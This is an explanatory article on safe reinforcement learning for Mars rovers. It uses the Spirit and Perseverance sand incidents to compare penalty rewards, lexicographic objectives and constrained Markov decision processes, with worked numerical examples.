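# Safe reinforcement learning for robots and planetary exploration: constraints, shields and lexicographic objectives

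## What choice does a robot face when the task leads through danger?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how machines can learn a task by trial and error while avoiding serious harm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for good results and learns which actions bring them. If the quickest way to the reward runs through danger, nothing in the basic method steers the program around it. This is harmless in a board game, but it can wreck a robot, and on another planet nobody can come to repair it.

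Suppose a rover on Mars has to examine an outcrop of bedrock on the far side of a field of sand. Driving straight across is the shorter route, but the wheels may sink into the sand and never come out. Going around would take days and leave less time and energy for examining the outcrop.

NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in much this way. In spring 2009 it was driving towards Von Braun, a rock-capped mound that NASA described as a possible place to study, when it sank into soft soil. According to NASA's *Spirit Finishes Pre-Winter Drives* (2010), its wheels had broken through a crust into the loose sand below. One of the six wheels had failed in 2006, and another failed while the rover was trying to get free. On one drive that December, Spirit turned its wheels far enough to travel 10 metres but moved 2 millimetres forward and sank 4 millimetres. In January 2010 NASA declared it a stationary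 research platform.

Its successor Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, has also run into sand, with better luck. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operates the rover, describes an attempt at Midtoya to reach bedrock of scientific interest up a sandy slope of about 20 degrees. The wheels slipped by more than 94%, so the rover advanced less than 6 metres for every 100 metres of wheel travel. The science team gave up the target and moved on.

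Sometimes the safe choice is also the best one for the task. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe a drive in 2022 whose start and finish lay 2.4 km apart, with a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops between them. The planners chose a 4.8 km route around it. They expected 200 to 250 metres a day on the long route and many days of less than 50 metres on the short one. The detour was both safer and faster, so no theory was needed to choose it. Midtoya is a harder case because the safe choice there meant going without the rock.

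### Why the choice is harder on Mars

When a warehouse robot gets stuck, someone loses an afternoon, but a stuck rover loses every observation it would have made afterwards. That loss can be large because a rover may work far longer than planned. Spirit's driving ended six years into a mission planned for three months.

Help from Earth also comes late. NASA's *Space Communications* gives the signal delay as 4 to 24 minutes each way. At Perseverance's top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, a rover driving while it waited for an answer would cover about 20 to 120 metres. Human drivers therefore send a route of waypoints in advance, usually no more than 100 metres apart according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and the rover has to deal with whatever it meets between them.

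Perseverance has very little computing power. Its two main processors run at 133 megahertz, as Rankin and colleagues note, with an extra chip to speed up image processing. The rover also carries a commercial processor more than 20 times as fast, but its memory isn't hardened against radiation, and Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 bits in that memory that flip at random. A decision method that needs heavy calculation at every step will have to do most of it on Earth.

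The ground is also hard to judge in advance. Maps from orbit typically show 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel. The rover's own navigation software measures only the shape of the terrain, so it can detect a boulder but not a sand trap. Planners have to mark suspected traps by hand, and they can be wrong too. In autumn 2024 Perseverance began to climb out of Jezero Crater by a route called Summerland Trail, which the team had expected to be simple because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. It turned out to be loose dust and sand under a thin, brittle crust. On several days the rover covered only about half the distance it would have managed on a less slippery surface, and once only a fifth of the planned route, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024).

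### The drive as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for this kind of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

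For a rover, the states can be places. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) took a 40-by-30 grid of cells from an elevation map of a region of Mars. At each step, the simulated rover could stay or move up, down, left or right. Any cell with a slope above 25 degrees counted as unsafe.

The probabilities account for actions that do not work as intended. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. When the drone tries to fly one cell north, it gets there with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building. Similarly, a rover on a sandy slope may slide sideways or stay still when commanded to drive forward.

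A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Unlike a route, which only lists the cells the rover should visit, a policy also specifies what the rover should do if it slides into an unplanned cell.

To compare policies one needs a single figure for how well each does the task, and that figure is the task return: the expected total reward a policy earns for the task, apart from any safety cost. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Many formulations also apply a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

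return = expected value of (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth about 35 now if it arrives after 10 steps, and about 12 if it arrives after 20. Discounting therefore penalizes a long detour even without any danger. It also shrinks the penalty for a distant disaster by the same factor, which a rover designer may not want.

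All this rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal is an adequate way to express a goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares this with an alternative that ranks several goals by priority. A major difference between safe learning methods is whether they combine safety and science in one sum.

### How a robot learns what its actions are worth

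If the designer knows every probability in the MDP, a computer can work out the best policy before the rover moves, which is called planning. Reinforcement learning is used when the probabilities or rewards are unknown and the robot has to learn from experience.

Many learning methods estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total reward (or cost) of taking a given action in a given state and following a policy from then on. Once the robot has good Q-values for the task, it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

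Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in the journal *Machine Learning* in 1992, improves these estimates one step at a time. After an action a in state s the robot observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the old estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and let the current estimate for "drive forward" at the edge of the sand be 20. The rover drives forward, loses 1 point for the energy it uses (r = −1), and reaches a cell whose best action has a Q-value of 50. Based on this experience alone, the value would be −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. The estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 towards 44 and becomes 22.4.

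Suppose that on the next attempt the same action leaves the rover permanently stuck. There is no reward and no next step, so this experience gives a value of 0, and the estimate falls only from 22.4 to 20.2. If the detour has a Q-value of 15, the learner would have to lose four rovers in a row before the estimate for driving forward dropped below that, to 14.7. A larger α would speed this up, but it would also make the learner overreact to all other chance events. Losing rovers in a simulator does no harm, but on Mars such losses rule out the plain method.

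### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

The finished policy must be safe to use, and the robot must also come to no harm while learning it. A method can meet the first demand and fail the second, as Q-learning does when the robot discovers a sand trap by driving into it a few times.

The second demand is difficult because learning requires exploration. A robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it will never find better ones. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, either while the robot explores or while it uses what it has learned. An exploring robot can take harmful actions out of ignorance, and one that only uses the best of what it has learned may still choose an unsafe action. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, object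 that in much of the work on safety constraints, most theoretical guarantees hold only once learning has settled down or only on average, which is not enough when a single violation can do the damage.

A rover can learn in simulation, where its failures damage no hardware, but the finished policy is only as safe as the simulated sand is realistic. At Summerland Trail, experienced drivers with years of data misjudged the sand, and a simulator built on the same knowledge would probably have been wrong too.

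### Hazards on the map and hazards still to find

What the robot knows at the start also matters. In the drone example, the buildings are on the map and only the wind is uncertain, so the designer can calculate the chance of a collision from each cell before the first flight and rule out actions that make a collision too likely.

Murali and colleagues study nearly the reverse case, in which the rover moves exactly as commanded but neither the scientific value nor the safety of the places around it is known in advance. It learns about both from noisy measurements as it drives. Because the dangerous cells can't be identified beforehand, even the first move could be unsafe unless the rover has at least a small patch of ground that its designers know to be safe.

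The 25-degree slope limit falls between these cases. The limit is fixed from the start, but the rover has to predict from elevation measurements which cells exceed it. A camera can measure slope from a distance, but the strength of a crust is much harder to judge that way. Spirit's wheels broke through a surface layer that hid soft material below, and the rover was already in that material by the time the evidence was clear. A real rover faces all of these problems at once, while its motion is uncertain and its knowledge of the ground is incomplete.

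### Four ways to the outcrop

A small example helps compare the methods. The rover is on one side of the sand, the outcrop is on the other, and the rover has four options. The numbers are invented.

| Option | What the rover does | Loss probability | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Remains where it is and gives up the outcrop | 0% | 0 |
| Detour | Drives the long way round and arrives with little time left | 1% | 40 |
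| Edge | Follows the margin of the sand, where rock lies nearer the surface | 2% | 70 |
| Direct | Crosses the middle of the sand | 10% | 100 |

Each option stands for a whole policy, from the first turn of the wheels to the end of the work at the outcrop. The loss probability is the probability that the rover is irrecoverably lost during this one drive. The task return is the average over all the ways the drive can go, and a lost rover counts as zero in that average. The possible losses are therefore already in the figures, and there is no need to multiply by the chance of survival again. (For Direct to average 100 when one run in ten earns nothing, the successful runs must earn about 111.)

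Moving from Detour to Edge adds 30 points of return and raises the risk by one percentage point, while moving from Edge to Direct adds another 30 points but raises the risk by eight percentage points. If the rover makes the same choice on ten similar drives, the chance of losing it rises to about 18% with Edge and 65% with Direct.

Counting a lost rover as zero is a simplification, because it treats the loss as the failure of one drive and leaves out the years of work that might have followed. The methods differ mainly in whether they account for that missing value as a penalty, a limit or an absolute priority. Assuming that a rover can stay put at zero risk is also a simplification. Spirit, parked for the winter with its solar panels tilted away from the sun, was expected to fall silent for months, and Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that an antenna problem had halted Perseverance's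 science work that November.

### The families of methods

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward when the robot does something dangerous, so the robot still maximises a single number. A constrained Markov decision process measures harm separately and seeks the highest task return that keeps expected harm within a set limit. To limit rare disasters, other methods restrict either the probability of a violation or the average harm over the worst outcomes. A shield checks each action against a safety model and blocks or replaces those that break the safety rule. Cautious exploration starts on ground that designers know is safe, extends it only as far as measurements justify, and always keeps a way back. Lexicographic objectives put the goals in strict order. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the learner maximises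 the first reward and pursues the second only as far as the first allows.

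## Can danger be priced into a single reward?

The penalty method treats danger as an expense. The designer decides how much task return a given amount of risk is worth, subtracts that amount, and lets the robot maximise what is left:

score = task return − w × loss probability

The weight w sets how much return the designer would give up to reduce risk. If the loss probability is in percentage points, a weight of 10 means giving up 10 points of return to make losing the rover one percentage point less likely. In a learning program, a one-off penalty of 1,000 points for losing the rover has the same effect (leaving discounting aside), because a 1% chance of a 1,000-point penalty lowers the average return by 10 points.

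The four ways to the outcrop score as follows at four different weights:

| Weight per percentage point | Stay | Detour | Edge | Direct | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 38 | 66 | 80 | Direct |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 0 | Edge |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −250 | Detour |
| 50 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −400 | Stay |

The highest-scoring option changes where w equals the extra return per extra percentage point of risk. That figure is 3.75 for Direct over Edge (30 divided by 8), 30 for Edge over Detour and 40 for Detour over Stay. Direct scores highest when w is below 3.75, Edge between 3.75 and 30, Detour between 30 and 40, and Stay above 40.

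### Setting the weight

The task return covers only the present drive, so the penalty has to account for the value of all the work the rover would have done afterwards. If that work is worth 3,500 points, the right weight is 35 and the rover should take the detour. Near the end of the mission, with perhaps 200 points of work left, the right weight is 2 and the rover should drive straight across. Nobody knows in advance how much work will be left. Spirit far outlasted its planned mission, so a weight based on the plan would have been much too low.

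A weight that works for one drive may also be wrong for the next. Suppose the designer tries 10, sees the rover choose Edge, and is content with the 2% risk. New images then suggest that the sand is firmer, and the estimated loss probability of Direct falls from 10% to 5%. Its return rises to about 106, because fewer runs end with nothing. Direct now scores 56 and Edge 50, so the rover takes Direct and accepts a 5% risk. To keep the rover on Edge, the designer would have to raise the weight above about 12.

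A more valuable outcrop has a similar effect. If every return triples, the three thresholds also triple, to 11.25, 90 and 120. At a weight of 10, the rover now drives straight across and takes a 10% risk. A weight of 50, which kept it parked before, now sends it along the edge.

This is sensible if the designer chose 10 to reflect how bad the risk is relative to the value of the science, since better science can justify more danger. But if the designer chose 10 only because it happened to give a 2% risk, the rover is now taking a risk nobody intended. The weight sets how much scientific gain justifies a given increase in risk, and the amount of risk the rover takes then depends on the terrain and the science.

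Some options cannot win at any weight. If Detour returned 30 instead of 40, Edge would beat it at every weight below 40 and Stay would beat it at every weight above 30. The rover would never take the detour, although it is the only option that does any science at a risk of only 1%. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe this as a known limit of weighted sums, which cannot select a good compromise if it lies in a dent in the curve of best trade-offs.

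### When preferences fit on one scale

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a single number can represent someone's preferences. They considered choices between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every way to the outcrop is a lottery in this sense. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
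- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, the preference survives when the same chance of some third lottery C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If and only if preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility.

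For rewards that arrive step by step, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) add a fifth axiom about time in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Adding the same first step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a discount factor specific to that step. They prove that, under their reading of the reward hypothesis, a goal can be expressed as a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms.

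The continuity axiom lets a designer represent danger as a finite penalty. Suppose a successful visit to the outcrop has a reward of 100, staying put has a reward of 0, and losing the rover has a reward of −L. Continuity guarantees a break-even point, the probability of loss at which the designer is indifferent between going and staying. If that point is 2%, then 0.98 × 100 = 0.02 × L, and L is 4,900. If it is 0.1%, L is 99,900. A designer who refuses any risk has no break-even point, so no finite L can represent that preference.

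### A danger without a price

In 1954 Hausner proved that even without Continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still follow expected utility, but each utility is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Vectors are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the first entry that differs decides the order regardless of later entries. With a single entry, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It does not specify how many entries a given set of preferences needs.

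*Beyond Scalar Rewards* supplies a condition under which the answer is two. Its "Safety First" axiom assumes a disaster so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. In symbols, for any lotteries p and q without the disaster and any ε (epsilon) above zero,

ε × disaster + (1 − ε) × p is worse than q.

A one-in-a-billion chance of losing the rover, with the best possible science otherwise, would be worse than certain survival with no science at all.

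Such a disaster breaks Continuity. Suppose a safe visit to the outcrop is better than staying put, and staying put is better than losing the rover. A mixture of the visit and the loss is then worse than staying put whenever the chance of loss is above zero, and better when that chance is exactly zero. No chance of loss makes the mixture and staying put equally good.

If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the result is a utility with two parts. A safe outcome has the utility (0, its task utility) and the disaster has (−1, 0). Averaged over a lottery, the first number is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is the expected task utility with the disaster counted as zero. This is also how the rover's task returns count a loss, so the four options become:

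- Stay: (0, 0)
- Detour: (−0.01, 40)
- Edge: (−0.02, 70)
- Direct: (−0.10, 100)

Stay wins on the first number, and the returns would matter only if two options were equally safe. A rover that followed this rule strictly would never drive while driving was riskier than parking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that such an order suits only goals that cannot be traded against each other, which may be less common in practice.

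Making the penalty infinite does not achieve the same result, because every option that carries any risk then scores minus infinity, so Edge and Direct get the same score. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) avoids this problem by first choosing the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, and then, among those, the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that reach it.

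A fixed limit on risk violates Independence as well as Continuity. If the designer accepts a risk of at most 2%, Edge is allowed and Direct is not. Now suppose the rover has an 80% probability of staying put and drives otherwise. If it drives by Direct, the total risk is 2% and the average return is 20. If it drives by Edge, the risk is 0.4% and the average return is 14. Both plans are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the plan with Direct, despite preferring Edge to Direct before. Bowling and colleagues use a reversal of this kind to show that constrained objectives do not fit the axioms.

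### How large a penalty is large enough?

No finite penalty can express the Safety First axiom in general, but for one known environment a large enough penalty leads to the same choice. This is because a finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For example, a 40-by-30 grid with five actions in each cell has 5 to the power of 1,200 of them, a number with 839 digits.

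Each policy has a loss probability. Call the difference between the lowest loss probability and the next lowest the gap. A policy that is not among the safest pays at least w × gap more in penalties than the safest ones do. In exchange it can gain at most the difference between the highest and the lowest task return. It therefore always loses if

w > (highest return − lowest return) / gap.

Only the safest policies are left. They all incur the same penalty, so the one with the highest return scores best and is also the lexicographic choice. Choosing at random among policies can't do better, because an average is never higher than the highest value in it.

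In the rover example, the formula gives a weight of (100 − 0) / 1 = 100, but a weight just above 40 is enough. The formula's weight is higher because it allows for a policy with both the highest return and the smallest extra risk, and no such policy exists here.

The argument depends on the gap. Suppose the rover could pass the sand at any distance, and the return were 40 times the square root of the loss probability in percentage points. With a weight of w on the loss probability, the best loss probability would be (20/w)² percent, which falls from 4% at a weight of 10 to 0.04% at a weight of 100 but never reaches zero at any finite weight.

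*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) turns similar reasoning into a formula for the penalty in tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. The formula multiplies the range of rewards per step by the longest expected duration of the task, then divides by a measure of how much the robot's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The more random the environment, the smaller this divisor and the larger the penalty. The paper's claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, whatever the task rewards, is too strong, because a robot needs no penalty when the safest route is also the most rewarding.

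Discounting can make the required penalty much larger. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems in which the robot can avoid failure if it acts correctly from the start. It proves that a finite penalty is always enough, and that larger ones remain safe, if the time between the point of no return and the failure itself has an upper limit. The required penalty grows exponentially with this delay. If a rover gets stuck 50 steps after entering a slope it can never leave, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about 1/194 of its size at the moment the rover decides whether to enter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies a similar test to Q-values: the penalty must be high enough that the worst safe future has a higher value than the best future after an unsafe action.

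### Unknown ground and very large penalties

On unknown ground, nobody can calculate the gap between the two safest routes, because it depends on loss probabilities the rover has not yet discovered. If that gap is 0.01 percentage points instead of one, the formula requires a weight of 10,000 instead of 100. A large enough weight exists for every known finite environment, but no single weight works for all of them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* defines its preferences without reference to any environment, and it accepts that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

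Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the robot estimate the penalty while it learns. Their program keeps track of the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for entering an unsafe state. They tested it on a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the grid more random.

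They also tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. Their learner failed far less often than an ordinary learner and two learners that handled cost as a separate constraint, but it earned lower returns. However, the estimate still grows partly through accidents. When actions have random outcomes, the penalty rises each time the robot enters an unsafe state, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

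Massiani and colleagues warn that setting an enormous penalty to be safe can lead to poor exploration or make the problem numerically hard to solve, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Q-learning illustrates the exploration problem. In the earlier example of the rover at the edge of the sand, the estimate for driving forward was 20 and the detour was worth 15. With a penalty of 10,000, one accident lowers the estimate for driving forward to −982, and it would take 34 successful crossings in a row to raise it above 15 again. A rover that always picks the action with the highest Q-value won't attempt any of those crossings, so one freak accident can make it abandon a good route permanently.

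Large penalties also obscure small differences in value. A neural network that estimates values to within 1% of a 10,000-point penalty may be off by 100 points, which is the whole range of returns in the rover example.

### Letting a safety-first learner find the weight

*Safety embedding*, a 2025 report on work in progress by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, proposes using a learner that already ranks its goals to find the weight. The goal is an environment with a single reward in which the best policy for an ordinary learner is also the one that puts safety first. Earlier methods of this type looked for the weight by repeatedly training agents, and in one set of experiments this search took about 86% of the computation.

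Safety embedding needs only one such training run. It starts with a lexicographic learning algorithm by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, which raises the weight on safety whenever safety gets worse during training. The designer then multiplies the safety reward by the final weight, adds the result to the task reward, and trains an ordinary learner on the sum.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with all randomness removed. The car earned task reward for speed, progress and reaching the end of the road. It earned safety reward for keeping to the centre of its lane and to the right-hand lane, and lost some for driving below 20 km/h. The penalty for a crash was 2,000 points. In three training runs, the weight on safety settled at about 5.7, compared with 1 for the task. The lexicographic learner avoided crashes and reached the goal in 98.7% of its test drives.

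The ordinary learner, trained on the combined reward, never crashed, but it also never reached the goal because it drove far below the minimum speed until time ran out. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues think it settled on a poor solution too early. At 10 km/h the car lost 0.35 points per step for being slow but could earn up to 0.625 for its position on the road, which is easier to hold at low speed. The researchers plan to raise the penalty for slow driving.

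When they used the same weight to train a car on a different road with an extra lane and an extra obstacle, it reached the goal without crashing in 98% of drives, though it ignored the right-hand lane. They conclude that the method had built a safe environment, since all the policies rarely crashed, but a policy that kept the car parked would also avoid crashes. There is also no proof that the method's final weight is large enough, and because the environment is deterministic, the experiments don't test how the combined reward would handle a route that is only probably safe.

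### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising one reward signal. They wrote that such a signal can represent weighted combinations of goals and an aversion to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and said these solutions often fail to generalise.

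Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a special case of a vector reward, one with a single entry. An agent that learns a separate value for each goal can also adapt quickly when priorities change. If mission planners raised the weight on risk from 10 to 35, a rover with separate values could switch from Edge to Detour at once, whereas one trained only on the combined reward would have to learn again. After an accident, separate values would also let engineers see whether the rover had underestimated the danger or had estimated it correctly and taken the risk anyway.

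Nangue Tasse and colleagues, by contrast, defend using a single reward. They point out that a separate cost signal can be as hard to design as a reward, so the designer may as well improve the reward. They regard their results as evidence that a single reward is enough, but only for tasks in which every unsafe state ends the run and all unsafe states are equally bad.

A single reward also cannot capture some goals for reasons unrelated to danger. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward based on the current state and action expresses the task, and it gives efficient algorithms that detect such cases. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with two states and two actions, where the designer accepts all policies that take different actions in the two states and no others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024)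 adds that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

For a rover, the loss of Continuity is probably the weaker objection. Every drive carries some risk and mission teams drive anyway, so they evidently trade safety for science. The stronger objection is that they would have to set the penalty for danger before they know the terrain. Planners may find it easier to say how much risk they will accept, for example 2% per drive. A penalty is poorly suited to enforcing such a limit, because, as Massiani and colleagues show, even when the penalty is exactly right, several policies can tie for the best score, and some of them exceed the permitted risk.

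## How does a constrained Markov decision process limit risk?

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), planners set a limit on risk and the computer looks for the highest task return within it. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A CMDP has the states, actions, probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP, plus a cost for each step and a limit d on the total cost. The solution is the policy with the highest task return among all policies that satisfy

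expected value of (c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + …) ≤ d.

Here c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of successive steps. A designer can give each kind of harm its own cost and limit.

Suppose the rover's cost is 1 at the step where it gets permanently stuck and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability of losing the rover, and d is the highest probability allowed. A cost can also measure milder harm, such as time spent on slopes above 25 degrees. The limit then applies only to the average, so a few drives can far exceed it if enough others stay well below it.

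Unlike a fixed penalty, a budget still limits risk when circumstances change. With a budget of 2%, the rover stays on Edge even if the sand turns out firmer or every return triples.

### Spending a 5% budget

Now let the planners accept a 5% risk of losing the rover on the drive to the outcrop. Direct alone is out of the question, because its loss probability is 10%. Edge uses two of the five percentage points and returns 70. The rover can do better than that by choosing at random. If it takes Direct with probability p and Edge otherwise,

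loss probability = 2% + p × 8%

task return = 70 + p × 30

The budget runs out at p = 3/8, so the rover takes Edge with probability 5/8 and Direct with probability 3/8, for a task return of 81.25. Unlike a strict ranking of goals, a budget does not reward being safer than required, so the best policy uses all five points.

No other mixture within the budget has a higher return. Suppose we subtract 3.75 points for each percentage point of risk, the weight at which Edge and Direct tied under the penalty method. Both then score 62.5, Detour scores 36.25 and Stay scores 0, so no mixture can score more than 62.5. A mixture within the budget loses at most 5 × 3.75 = 18.75 points to this penalty, so its return cannot exceed 62.5 + 18.75 = 81.25. The weight of 3.75 is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem. It is also the rate at which a slightly larger budget raises the best return, so one more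 percentage point of permitted risk would add 3.75 points.

The best policy is random because the risk budget falls between two options and only a mixture can use all of it. Engineers may well dislike this, because the 5% limit applies only before the random draw. Afterwards the rover faces a risk of either 2% or 10%, and if the draw selects Direct, the team has to send it on a drive they know is twice as risky as their limit. A team that would refuse should allow only deterministic policies and accept a return of 70.

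Allowing random choice also gives a CMDP a weakness of the penalty method. If Detour returned 30 instead of 40, a CMDP with a budget of 1% would also reject it, because parking half the time and taking Edge the other half gives an average return of 35 at the same risk. The CMDP would choose Detour only if random choice were forbidden.

Planners also have to say what period the budget covers. A 5% risk on each of ten drives gives a 40% chance of losing the rover. If the 5% budget covers all ten drives and the planners divide it evenly, each drive gets about 0.5%. Under the best mixture, the rover then stays parked half the time and takes the detour the other half, for an average return of 20.

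### Solving a known problem exactly

Choosing among four given options takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A full policy, however, must specify an action for every cell of the map, and the expected return is a complicated function of those actions because the probability of reaching a late decision is the product of the probabilities of the steps before it.

Linear programming gets around this by changing the unknowns. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the rover takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The task return is then the sum of x(s, a) × reward over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) × cost. Both sums are linear in x, so the budget is another linear limit.

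The frequencies also have to describe a drive that could really happen. The rover cannot leave a cell more often than it arrives there, which gives one balance equation for each state s′:

total of x(s′, a) over all actions = probability of starting in s′ + γ × total over all s and a of [x(s, a) × probability that a leads from s to s′]

Once a solver has found the frequencies, dividing each action's frequency in a cell by the total for that cell gives the policy. Suppose that for a cell at the edge of the sand the solution gives 0.5 for "follow the margin" and 0.3 for "drive straight on". The rover then reaches that cell 0.8 times per drive on average, so the policy there is to follow the margin with probability 0.5/0.8 = 5/8 and drive straight on with probability 3/8.

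For a grid of 40 by 30 cells with five actions, the linear programme has 6,000 unknowns, 1,200 balance equations and one budget, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. A solvable linear programme of this kind has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than equations and limits, here 1,201. Each cell the rover visits needs at least one non-zero frequency, so at most one cell has two. With a single budget, the rover therefore has to choose at random in at most one cell and can follow fixed instructions everywhere else.

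All this requires the transition probabilities, which nobody has for unknown ground. An exact solution is also impractical when the states and actions are continuous or very numerous, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

### Why the starting point matters

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy can be best from every starting state. This no longer holds in a CMDP, because the budget usually applies to the average over all starting states. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of test tasks built on the video game Doom, defines its budget this way.

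If half of the rover's drives start beside the sand and half on bare rock, where it can reach its target without risk, a 5% limit on average risk allows it to take Direct on every drive that starts at the sand, since half of 10% is 5%. The best policy there is no longer the mixture of Edge and Direct, even though the sand is the same. The drives across the sand now carry twice the stated limit, and the drives on rock bring the average back down to 5%. If the planners want 5% to hold for every starting point, they have to impose a separate limit for each.

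The same issue arises when a rover replans halfway. If it starts again with the full 5% risk budget, it leaves out the risk it has already run. The new plan has to stay within what remains of the budget.

### How discounting weakens a safety limit

Many learning algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, so a late disaster uses up less of the budget, just as discounting shrinks a late penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss at step 100 counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a loss. If every loss happens at that step, a discounted budget of 1% allows a true loss probability of about 2.7%. A loss at step 459 or later counts for less than 0.01, so a policy that is certain to destroy the rover, but never before step 459, would still satisfy the 1% limit.

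Designers can overlook the effect of discounting because they often start from a limit per step. *TRC* (2023) converts a per-step limit d into a total budget of d/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a constant cost d at every step. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.0001 per step becomes a budget of 0.01. This conversion is reasonable for gradual costs such as wear on a wheel motor, but less so for the loss of a rover, which happens only once and counts for less the later it happens.

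For a drive of known length, the cleanest solution is to leave the safety cost undiscounted. A designer who has to use a discounting algorithm can lower the limit instead. On a drive of 100 steps, a discounted limit of 0.37% guarantees a true loss probability of at most 1%, because every loss counts for at least 0.37. However, this limit is too strict on early losses, whose probability it holds to about 0.37%.

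### Learning the price of risk

When the model is unknown, the usual approach is to learn the Lagrange multiplier together with the policy. The multiplier, written λ (lambda), has the same role as the penalty weight, but the designer no longer has to guess it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy for the combined reward r − λ × c.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average total cost.
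3. Raise λ if the cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it go under zero: new λ = λ + η × (cost − d), where η (eta) sets the size of the correction.

The steps below apply the procedure to the rover example with a 5% budget and η = 0.1. They assume that the learner finds the best single option in every round, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Round | λ | Score of Edge | Score of Direct | Choice | Loss probability | Change in λ |
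|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 62.0 | 60 | Edge | 2% | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 62.6 | 63 | Direct | 10% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 61.6 | 58 | Edge | 2% | −0.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 62.2 | 61 | Edge | 2% | −0.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 62.8 | 64 | Direct | 10% | +0.5 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 61.8 | 59 | Edge | 2% | −0.3 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 62.4 | 62 | Edge | 2% | −0.3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 63.0 | 65 | Direct | 10% | +0.5 |

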